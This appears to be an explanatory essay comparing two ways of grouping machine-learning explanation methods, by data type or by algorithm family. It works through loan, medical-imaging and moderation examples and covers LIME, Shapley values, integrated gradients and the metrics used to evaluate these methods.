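# Grouping explanation methods by data type or by algorithm: which helps someone choose one

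## What explanation methods are and how they can be grouped

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a machine-learning model, and usually one input to it, and returns an account of why the model gave its output. Researchers have published many of these methods, and surveys group them in different ways. Some group them first by the kind of data the model takes in and the kind of explanation a person receives, while others start with the algorithm that produces the explanation. The difference matters most to someone who already has a model and has to choose a method for it.

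A bank in the United States that uses a model to score loan applications must, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, send each applicant it refuses a notice stating the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the official interpretation of the rule requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty still stands. In a hospital that uses a model to read scans, clinicians want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence or on something incidental in the image. A firm that screens comments for online platforms in the European Union has clients who must justify each removal. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons,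 which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a means for users to understand and challenge a decision. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025), an article on how the act works in practice, adds that these statements go into a public database. The act requires the grounds for a removal, not an account of how the model works, but if a model made the decision, someone has to work out what the grounds were.

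The bank's model takes in a row of a table, the hospital's model takes in an image, and the firm's model takes in a text. All three may be black boxes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a predictor as a function *b* that maps a record of features to a label. It counts the predictor as a black box when people cannot follow the reasoning behind the function and the output gives no clue to it. A model can therefore be a black box even if nothing about it is secret. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a common image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A printout of all of them would be a complete explanation, but nobody could use it. The paper treats this as a trade-off between completeness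 and interpretability, so any explanation a person can read leaves something out.

### Three standard distinctions

Post-hoc methods explain a finished model, while intrinsic methods are models designed to be readable. If the bank decides on loans with a small decision tree, a clerk can follow the branches and read off the reasons, so the explanation is intrinsic. If the bank keeps its neural network and fits a small tree to the network's outputs, the tree is a post-hoc explanation. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey for practitioners, points out that a very large number of simple rules is as hard to work through in one's head as an opaque model. Intrinsic models don't have to be simple, however. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) trained networks that compute their output as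 a weighted sum of a few learned concepts, so that the weights are the explanation. On handwritten digits, an easy task, accuracy was 99.11% with no constraint on the weights and 98.7% under the strongest constraint, which forced the weights to vary slowly from one input to the next.

A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The refused applicant wants a local explanation. The bank's risk officer wants a global one, to learn whether the model relies on postcodes across all applications. A handful of refusals would not be a safe basis for judging this.

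Finally, methods differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a model-specific one needs a certain kind of model or a view of its internals. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers random parts of an image and records how the model's output changes, so it works on any image classifier. Grad-CAM, also for images, uses gradients and activations from inside a convolutional network. A hospital that bought its model from a vendor and sees only the scores can run RISE but not Grad-CAM.

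Most combinations of these labels are possible. RISE is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, but so are methods that return an if-then rule and methods that return an altered loan application. Someone at the bank who has chosen all three labels still does not know what kind of explanation the applicant will read.

### What an explanation can look like

Four explanation types cover most of what methods return.

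Feature importance gives each input feature a score for how much it pushed the output up or down, such as −0.4 for missed payments and +0.1 for income. For an image, a saliency map shows these scores over pixels or regions.

A rule is an if-then statement that gives conditions under which the model produces a certain output. For example, if an applicant has more than two missed payments and an income below 30,000, the model refuses the application. The applicant can see which conditions applied, but not how much each one mattered.

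A prototype is an example that represents a class or resembles the case at hand, such as an earlier scan with the same diagnosis. The clinician has to work out which similarities between that scan and the current one matter.

A counterfactual is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different output. For a rejected application, it might be the same application with one fewer missed payment, which the model approves. An applicant can act on a counterfactual if the change is one a person can make.

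### What a taxonomy is for

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field and combined their terms into one scheme. They wanted it to give beginners an overview, help practitioners find a method that fits their case and compare it with similar ones, and help researchers notice combinations of traits that nobody has tried. A scheme can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. For example, a teacher may want methods with the same mathematics grouped together. That grouping doesn't help a bank that needs explanations it can put in a letter if half the methods in the group return something else.

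One can group explanation methods by their input, their output, or how they compute the explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel note that most methods work without modification only for certain tasks and data types, so the input matters. The output is what the applicant or clinician sees. The computation determines what access to the model the method needs and often how long it takes to run.

Published surveys seldom group methods by a single criterion. Guidotti and colleagues divide the field by the problem a method solves (explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting a model, or building a transparent one), then by the kind of explanation, then by the kind of black box, and record the data type as a label on each entry. Gilpin and colleagues group methods by whether they explain how a network processes an input or what information it holds. *Principles and Practice of Explainable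 Machine Learning* has a single list of explanation types, which include a format ("visual"), a scope ("local"), an output ("by example") and a way of computing ("by simplification"). Its comparison table lists LIME under simplification and KernelSHAP under feature relevance, although both of these widely used methods can give the user a score for each feature. A reader who wants such scores and looks only under feature relevance will miss LIME.

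### How researchers measure an explanation

Once a person has two candidate methods, the obvious next step is to test them. Benchmarks rely on a small stock of measures.

Fidelity is the oldest idea of the group and the simplest. Where the explanation is itself a small model *h*, such as a tree or a set of rules, one runs it and the black box *b* on the same set of examples *E* and counts how often they agree. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives the formula, here in simpler notation:

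$$\text{fidelity}(h,b)=\frac{|\{x\in E : h(x)=b(x)\}|}{|E|}$$

A tree that matches the bank's network on 930 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 0.93. This calculation does not use the true outcomes of the loans, so if the network is wrong about an applicant, a tree with high fidelity should be wrong in the same way.

Feature importance is harder to score like this, because a list of scores does not predict anything by itself. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes building a predictor from the scores and testing it against the black box on fresh data. The test result is reported with a measure of how nearly additive the black box is, meaning how close its output is to a sum of separate contributions. Together, the two numbers let a reader distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no list of separate scores could have described well.

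Stability concerns what happens to the explanation when the input changes a little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it with a local Lipschitz ratio, the largest change in the explanation *e* relative to the change in the input, over all inputs *x′* in a small neighbourhood *N(x)*:

$$L(x)=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

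A low value means a stable explanation. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they take the neighbours from the test set instead. In one example, the ResNet classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and a nearly identical copy 0.7307, yet the two saliency maps looked very different. They also found that methods that run the model on altered inputs were mostly less stable than methods that use its gradients, an early sign that the algorithm behind an explanation can matter to the person who reads it.

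They do not name an ideal value for the ratio, and there is a good reason not to aim for zero. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, so a correct explanation has to change sharply between them. If it changes by 1 while the input changes by 0.02, the ratio is 50 even though the explanation is correct.

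Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion curves to test saliency maps without relying on human opinion. The usual test at the time checked whether the map fell inside a box a person had drawn around the object. But a model may recognise a car by the road under it, in which case a map that highlights the road is correct but scores poorly on the box test.

For deletion, one removes pixels in order of importance, most important first, and plots the probability *p* of the predicted class against the fraction *t* removed. The score is the area under the curve:

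$$\text{deletion}=\int_0^1 p(x \text{ without its top fraction } t)\,dt$$

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as each quarter of the image is removed. The area under the curve is about 0.23. With a worse map, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for an area of about 0.54. A lower area is better for deletion. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, so a higher area is better.

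The scores depend on how pixels are removed. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may lead the model to classify it as a balloon.

Faithfulness, as a number, is usually a correlation. (Many papers also use the word for the general demand that an explanation match the model.) Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, pick random sets *S* of features, all of the same size, and set each to a baseline, the reference value that stands for "feature absent". They then correlate the summed importance of the features in *S* with the change in the model's output, where *b* now stands for a score or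 probability:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} e_i,\; b(x)-b(x \text{ with } S \text{ at baseline})\Big)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the features with high scores changes the output. Researchers must again choose a baseline. Some use the average of the training data, and others use an input for which the model's output is close to zero. The choice matters because setting income to zero is very different from setting it to the average. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoid this problem because one can switch off a concept by setting its weight to zero, which most models don't allow.

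None of these measures can pick out a best method, partly because there is rarely a right answer to compare against. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for feature importance, acknowledges that the usual metrics give only a rough indication of how methods compare, because nobody knows the true scores. A tester can avoid this problem by using a transparent model whose workings are known, which *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) lists as the white box check. But a method that does well on a small decision tree may still do badly on the hospital's network.

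The measures also contradict one another. Suppose a comment contains two insults, either of which is enough for the firm's model to flag it, and an explanation names only the first. If only that word is kept, the model still flags the comment, so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency. If that word is deleted, the model still flags the comment because of the second insult, so the explanation fails a test of comprehensiveness, which requires the score to fall. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They do not consider this a measurement error. A list of important words can mean either that those words were enough or that they were needed, and which meaning to test depends on how the explanation will be used.

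The conflict is common in practice too. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) evaluated 17 methods with 20 metrics on images, 3D volumes and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. On images, the metrics agreed well about some methods, but for four others, including DeepLIFT and plain occlusion, they agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. A method called Expected Gradients performed best overall, but that result is an average over the metrics they chose, and they did not test tables or text.

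These metrics also apply only to certain kinds of explanation. Deletion, insertion and the faithfulness correlation all need a score for each feature, and fidelity needs something that can make predictions. The bank therefore can't use them to decide whether a counterfactual or a list of scores would serve its applicant better. It has to make that choice before running any benchmark, and whoever makes it will probably start from a list of methods that someone else has already grouped. The question is which grouping leads that person to a suitable explanation with the fewest mistakes.

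## Finding a method by data type

The data-type scheme grew out of an older one in which data type came last. In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues first ask which of four problems a method solves. With *b* for the black box, *D* for a dataset and *x* for one record, they define the problems roughly as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{model explanation:}&\quad f(b,D)=c_g\\
\text{outcome explanation:}&\quad \varepsilon(b,c_l,x)=e\\
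\text{inspection:}&\quad f(b,D)=v\\
\text{transparent design:}&\quad L(D)=c
\end{aligned}$$

Model explanation returns a readable predictor *c<sub>g</sub>*, such as a decision tree, that imitates the black box *b* on all inputs. Outcome explanation covers only *b*'s output for one record *x*. It derives the explanation *e* from a readable predictor *c<sub>l</sub>* that only has to imitate *b* near *x*. Inspection produces a picture *v* of how *b* behaves, such as a plot of refusals against income. In transparent design, a learner *L* trains a readable model *c* directly on the data, so there is no black box to explain.

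These definitions don't depend on the form of *x*, which could be a loan application or a scan. The data type appears only as a column in the survey's summary table. Of the 54 methods in that table, 40 accept only tabular data, six only images and two only text, while six accept any data. The six image-only methods are listed under three different problems, so someone at the hospital would have to go through most of the survey to find them all.

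Bodria, Giannotti, Guidotti and colleagues rewrote this taxonomy "from a data type perspective" in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021; revised journal version 2023). They call their scheme explanation-based, which can confuse a reader who has heard of it as the data-type scheme. The reader picks a data type, then an explanation type available for it, and finds a list of methods.

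### The grid

The survey has a grid with a column each for tables, images and text, and a small sample of every kind of explanation.

The column for tabular data contains rules and feature importance. The sample rule predicts an income of at most $50,000 for anyone with no more than a college education. The image column contains saliency maps and concept attribution, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes for the class "zebra". The text column contains sentence highlighting, which colours each word by its contribution, and attention, which gives a matrix of scores for how the words in a sentence relate to each other.

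Prototypes and counterfactuals appear in all three columns. The sample counterfactual for images changes a handwritten 3 into an 8. The one for text changes "The movie is not that bad" to "The movie is that bad", which switches the model's rating from positive to negative.

That makes eight entries, but saliency maps and sentence highlighting are both feature importance, drawn over pixels or words. Counting them as such leaves six explanation types. Feature importance, prototypes and counterfactuals are available for every data type, while rules, concept attribution and attention each belong to a single column. The data type therefore narrows the choice less than the grid suggests.

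Data type narrows the choice of method most clearly for rules. A reader can understand a condition on income but not one on the brightness of a single pixel. Guidotti and colleagues pointed out that trees, rules and linear models cannot work directly on images and text, and that someone first has to transform the input into something readable.

### Looking up a method for a loan model

Suppose the bank's model consists of boosted trees, which are many small decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model is already in use, and the bank must tell a refused applicant why they were refused.

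Starting with the column for tables removes saliency maps, concept attribution, sentence highlighting and attention, and leaves feature importance, rules, prototypes and counterfactuals.

The second step is to pick one of these four. The grid includes a sample of each but no guidance on choosing between them. The law requires the principal reasons for the refusal, which points towards feature importance or rules. A counterfactual would show the applicant what to change, but the easiest thing to change may not be the main reason for the refusal.

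The last step is to read the list of methods for tables. Bodria and colleagues label each method as intrinsic or post-hoc, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific. The bank needs a post-hoc method that can explain a single output and works on boosted trees. Applying these conditions in turn gives the following numbers.

| Explanation type | Methods listed for tables | Post-hoc | Also local | Also usable on boosted trees |
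|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Rules | 16 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Prototypes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactuals | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 22 | 17 | 13 |

Using the last column takes some outside knowledge, because the label "model-specific" does not name the model. TSP, the only prototype method left, has this label. The 2018 table has a column for the kind of black box and lists TSP under tree ensembles, so the bank can use it. Someone with only the newer table would have to look up TSP to find that out.

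So the look-up cuts 31 methods to 13, or to five if the bank has settled on feature importance. That helps, but the bank still has to choose among the five, and sometimes among versions of the same method. SHAP, which divides a model's output among the features by a rule from game theory, comes in five versions. Bodria and colleagues used the version for trees on a model built with XGBoost, a common library for boosted trees. On a model built with CatBoost, another boosted-tree library, they used the version that works on any model. Both models take tables as input and both explanations are lists of scores, so the bank can't use either step of the scheme to decide which version to run.

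The scheme also leaves out the person who will read the explanation. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme as a taxonomy of input data and output representations, and build their own framework around audiences: developers, owners, regulators, domain experts and the public. The refused applicant and the bank's risk officer would both start in the column for tables, although they need different things from an explanation. Readers also differ in how much time they have. Guidotti and colleagues observed that someone responding to a disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan procedure leaves room for a longer one. They found that none of the work they reviewed had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

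### The case for starting with the data

The main argument for grouping methods by data type is that users know their data type before anything else. This is true for the bank, the hospital and the comment-screening firm. Anyone can tell a scan from a spreadsheet without training, but they would need to do some reading to decide whether a method is "perturbation-based".

Choosing a method by data type works less well when a record mixes several kinds of data. A loan application may include a paragraph in which the applicant explains a missed payment, and the grid has no column for a table with text in it. What a person sees also differs from what the model receives. As Guidotti and colleagues note, images and texts have to become vectors before a model can process them. If the firm's model works from word counts, it receives a row of numbers, and a method for tables would run on it. The text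 column is probably still the sensible choice, since the client has to read the explanation next to the comment.

The bank also knows just as early that its model consists of boosted trees and that it has to explain one refusal. Starting with the data type is justified only if it helps the bank choose a method more than starting with these facts would.

Supporters of grouping by data type can reply that it removes incompatible methods at once, but how many it removes depends on the data type. In the 2018 table, a bank that filters by data type first keeps 46 of the 54 methods, 40 for tables and six for any data. If it filters by problem first and looks only at outcome explanation, it keeps seven. Applying both filters, in either order, leaves LIME and a rule-based method called MES. The difference is smaller for the hospital, which keeps 12 methods if it filters by data type first and seven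 if it filters by problem first.

Those numbers come from a time when few methods explained single outputs. In the 2021 list, 17 of the 31 methods for tables are both post-hoc and local, so the problem is less severe now. Filters still give the same final list in any order if the labels are right, so putting the data type first changes only how much a person has to read.

Filtering by data type also works much better for some explanation types than for others. In the 2021 list, all 16 rule methods accept only tables, so someone with images can rule them all out. Four of the seven feature-importance methods accept any data, so filtering by data type never eliminates them.

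I think the better argument is about comparison, because methods that return the same thing end up next to each other.

 

Bodria and colleagues ran two rule methods, Anchors and LORE, on the same records from a census dataset, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The Anchors rules relied on education and on marital or family status. The LORE rules used education, occupation and capital gains, but not family relationships. A reader can see this disagreement quickly because both methods return rules. It would be hard to compare a rule with a saliency map in the same way.

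This arrangement also helps people choose how to test an explanation, since a test often suits only some types of explanation. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed how researchers test explanations and listed some tests meant for counterfactuals, such as measuring how much effort a user would need to follow the suggestion.

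Two explanations of the same type can still mean different things. DALEX, a toolkit for explaining models, can draw two bar charts of feature importance for one prediction. For one person in the census data, sex raised the prediction in the first chart and lowered it in the second. The charts look alike but come from different calculations, so a bank that has to show it does not discriminate would need to know which calculation produced the chart it was using.

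The samples in the grid help people who will never read the mathematics. A compliance officer can quickly see that a matrix of attention scores does not belong in a letter to a customer. But the samples are tidier than real explanations can be. The sample rule has a single condition on education, while one of the rules LORE returned for the census data includes the condition "Race > 0.86", presumably because the dataset stores categories as numbers. The sample counterfactual for tables replaces an education below college level with one above a master's degree, and a bank could hardly send that as advice. Before choosing a method, the bank should look at explanations of its own refusals.

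### Sorting by format, and counting the papers

*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) sorts more than 200 articles by whether the explanation is numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. It labels the input data separately. Vilone and Longo argue that the format should suit the reader, with rules for developers, who want the model's logic, and pictures or sentences for the public, since many people find numbers dull and hard to follow.

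But format is easy to change afterwards. The bank can turn a list of scores into a bar chart or a sentence naming the two largest, though it would have to run another method to get a counterfactual. Sorting by format can also hide what an explanation is for. Vilone and Longo place a method called Feature Tweaking under numbers because it returns the size of the shift that would move an input into another class. An applicant would call that advice on what to change, and someone looking for counterfactuals would not think to look under numbers.

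Nauta and colleagues come closer to the grid. They deliberately ignore how a method constructs its explanation and label each paper by data type and explanation type, along with four other properties. Their collection covers 312 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, all of which introduce a method. A paper can have several labels, so the shares overlap:

| Label | Share of papers | Approximate number |
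|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance scores | 27% | 84 |
| Explains a single output | 64% | 200 |
| Shows a global property of the model | 30% | 94 |
| Explains a neural network | 75% | 234 |
| Works on any model | 15% | 47 |

The collection covers varied data types, most often images, text and tables. In the 2018 survey, three quarters of the methods were for tables only. Part of the difference probably arises because the older survey covers work going back to the 1990s, when researchers were extracting trees and rules from small neural networks, while Nauta and colleagues searched some conferences devoted to computer vision or language.

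The methods also cluster within the columns. Most heat maps explain image models, and most explanations written as text are for models that read text, while feature importance is used for every data type. A hospital looking for saliency maps for images would therefore find a long list, since this is one of the most crowded parts of the field. The bank would have little choice if it wanted prototypes, because only one of the four methods listed for tables can explain a single output of a finished model. And because three quarters of the papers deal with neural networks, a method listed under the correct data type may still be useless for boosted trees.

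Nauta and colleagues have no label for counterfactuals. They reason that a counterfactual answers a different question but still takes the form of another kind of explanation, such as an example or a generated image. This is consistent, but a bank looking for counterfactuals would have to search several categories. LORE returns both a rule and the changes that would reverse the decision, but Bodria and colleagues' grid lists it only under rules, so a reader who goes straight to counterfactuals will miss it.

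### Gaps and wrong labels

Columns for tables, images and text do not cover all data. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues knew of no work on explaining models for other kinds of data. Such work soon appeared, and the 2023 version of the newer survey has a separate section for time series and graphs. Nauta and colleagues also needed labels for video and for the tables of users and items behind recommendation systems. A scheme that starts with the data needs a new column for each new kind of input, even when the methods in it are old.

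Some methods are mislabelled in ways that directly affect the loan look-up. In their 2021 table, Bodria and colleagues mark layer-wise relevance propagation as model-agnostic, but it works by passing a neural network's output score back through the layers to the input. Boosted trees have no such layers, so a bank that trusted the label would waste time trying to apply the method to them. The table also lists neural additive models as post-hoc, although such a model makes the predictions itself, with one small network for each feature. To use one, the bank would have to replace its boosted trees.

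TREPAN is mislabeled in the opposite direction. It builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network, and the 2021 survey calls it model-specific. Three years earlier, Guidotti and colleagues had explained that TREPAN only sends inputs to the network and reads the outputs, so it could imitate any other model. The bank's risk officer, who wants a readable summary of the whole model, would reject TREPAN because of that label. The officer would have to know how the algorithm works to spot the error.

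## Finding a method by algorithm

The risk officer would have seen immediately from a list sorted by algorithm that TREPAN works on any model. Someone choosing by algorithm family starts with what access they have to their model. The bank can run its boosted trees on any application, real or invented. The hospital can also run its network on any input, but it may not be able to examine the network's internals if a vendor keeps them private.

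### The main families

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divide methods into surrogates, local perturbations, propagation and meta-explanations.

Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the outputs of the complex one and present the simple model as the explanation. LIME does this around a single input. It works on any model, but it has to run that model many times. Samek and Müller report that one explanation took several minutes for GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

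Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output responds. Occlusion, for example, masks one part of an image at a time. Samek and Müller also put gradients in this group. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is how fast the output changes when that feature changes very slightly, so we can think of it as the response to a tiny perturbation. A neural network can compute the gradients for all its inputs in one backward pass. Gradients are useless for the bank, because the output of a set of decision trees changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

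Propagation methods work like layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in which each neuron divides its share of the output score among the neurons that feed it. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it takes far less computation than LIME, but the user must have access to the model's layers.

Meta-explanations are built from other explanations. Spectral relevance analysis clusters the heat maps for many images to find the strategies a model uses. It found four clusters for one classifier's "horse" images. In two of them, the model recognised the images by a copyright tag that was common on the horse photographs in the dataset.

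Some methods fit more than one of these groups. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Samek and Müller describe it next to LIME because both sample around the input, but add that it could equally count as a gradient method.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It looks for a simple model *g* that imitates the black box *b* near the input *x*:

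$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(b(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

*G* is the set of allowed simple models, usually linear ones. Each *z* is an altered copy of the input, and *z′* is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros marking which parts are present or absent. The weight *π* is larger for copies closer to the original, based on a distance *D* and a width *σ*. The penalty *Ω* keeps *g* short enough to read.

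The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a comment.
2. Switch off a random selection of the parts, and repeat this *N* times.
3. Run the model on each altered copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Choose the *K* most useful parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, then fit a weighted linear regression on those parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

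Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes. Hardware is faster now, but the number of times the model must run still determines how long an explanation takes.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes two limits of its method. First, the scores cannot explain the model's output if the chosen parts cannot express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, and removing patches will not show this. Second, a linear *g* may not fit if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The user can check for this second problem by measuring how well *g* matches the outputs recorded in step 3.

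### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members and the model's output is what they have won. Let *v(S)* be the output when only the features in the set *S* are known, and let *d* be the number of features. The score of feature *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

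where *F* is the set of all features. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure:

1. Decide how to compute *v(S)*, which means deciding what to put in place of the unknown features.
2. Put the features in some order and reveal them one at a time.
3. Record how much the output changes when feature *i* appears.
4. Repeat for every possible order and average the changes.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, LRP and a related propagation method called DeepLIFT, all return the same kind of object, a constant plus one score for each feature that is present:

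$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i$$

They then proved that only Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties. Local accuracy means the constant and the scores add up to the model's output. Missingness means an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score does not fall.

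The proof assumes a fixed *v*, which can be chosen in several ways. One is to fill the unknown features with values from other rows of the data, regardless of the known features. Another is to use only values that are plausible given the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these agree only when the features are independent, so two programs can both compute correct Shapley values for an applicant and return different scores.

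### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients for neural networks. A plain gradient describes the model only at the input itself, where the output may have levelled off. Their method adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial b\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

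In practice, the user picks a baseline *x′*, computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line from *x′* to the input *x*, averages the gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its values in *x* and *x′*. This takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, *b(x)* − *b(x′)*, a property called completeness.

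### The same function under four methods

Let the model be *b*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂, the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The model outputs 6 for the input and 0 for the baseline.

For integrated gradients, the points on the line are (2*α*, 3*α*). The gradient with respect to *x*₁ is the value of *x*₂, which is 3*α*, and the gradient with respect to *x*₂ is 2*α*:

$$IG_1=2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=3,\qquad IG_2=3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=3$$

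For the Shapley values, an unknown feature takes its baseline value of 0, so the output is 0 unless both features are known. In either order, the first feature to become known adds 0 to the output and the second adds 6. Each feature's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 3.

Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the input, (3, 2), and multiplies it by the feature values. This gives 6 for each feature and a total of 12, twice the output.

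LIME's result depends on how it weights the combinations of present and absent features. Suppose it runs the model on all four combinations and fits a linear model with no penalty. If it halves a combination's weight for each absent feature, the best fit has scores of 4 and 4 and a constant of about −2.67. If it weights all four combinations equally, the scores are 3 and 3 and the constant is −1.5.

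| Method | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ | Constant plus scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LIME, weights halved per absent feature | 4 | 4 | 5.33 |
| LIME, equal weights | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

A chart for the applicant would show the same two bars of equal height for all five rows, but only the top two rows account for the output exactly.

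Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 1 and *x*₂ a score of 0, because *x*₁ is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at 0 until both features change from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice somewhat subjective. If a credit score worked like this, an applicant could learn from integrated gradients which factor was holding the score down, and from Shapley values that the score depended on having both.

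### Methods that remove features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, regard the usual families of explanation methods as "loose collections" whose members seldom share an exact mechanism. They propose a stricter grouping for methods that measure what happens when a model loses some of its features. Three choices define such a method: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. They describe 26 methods this way.

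| Method | How it removes a feature | Behaviour it watches | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero | One output | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| RISE | Sets it to zero | One output | Average output when the feature is present |
| LIME for images | Sets it to a default value | One output | Fitted linear model |
| LIME for tables | Draws a different value at random | One output | Fitted linear model |
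| KernelSHAP | Draws values from other rows | One output | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Draws values from other rows | Error over the whole dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| SAGE | Draws values that fit the known features | Error over the whole dataset | Shapley value |

In this scheme, a method is local or global depending on which model behaviour it explains. LIME has two rows because it removes features differently for images and for tabular data.

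The choices are independent, so one can be changed without changing the others. Covert and colleagues built and tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. On the census income data, they compared 30 combinations for 256 people. Drawing each missing value separately from the data gave almost the same scores as drawing them together from one row. Filling in averages, or values spread evenly over the possible range, gave very different scores. So replacing one removal step with another in the same program may barely change the scores or change them greatly, and nobody could predict which from the explanation type.

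Whether an explanation is lawful can also depend on the removal step. Covert and colleagues favour replacing removed features with values that fit the known ones, and prove that no other approach is consistent with both the true distribution of the data and the laws of probability. But this approach gives equal scores to two perfectly correlated features even if the model uses only one of them. They consider this useful for detecting bias, but it could lead the bank's letter to name a factor that the model never scored, when the law requires the factors it did score. KernelSHAP's usual setting avoids this problem but runs the model on combinations of values that no real applicant has.

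### What a family has in common

The most practical thing that methods with similar algorithms share is how much computation they need, which the bank can't learn from the data type. A method that removes each feature alone needs one altered input per feature, so 20 features require 20 altered inputs. An exact Shapley value needs every subset of the features, and so do the exact versions of LIME's and RISE's summaries. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 subsets. Methods that need every subset therefore rely on sampling when there are many features, unless they can exploit the model's structure. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for trees, does exploit it, and its computing time grows far more slowly with the number of features, which is a good reason for the bank to consider it.

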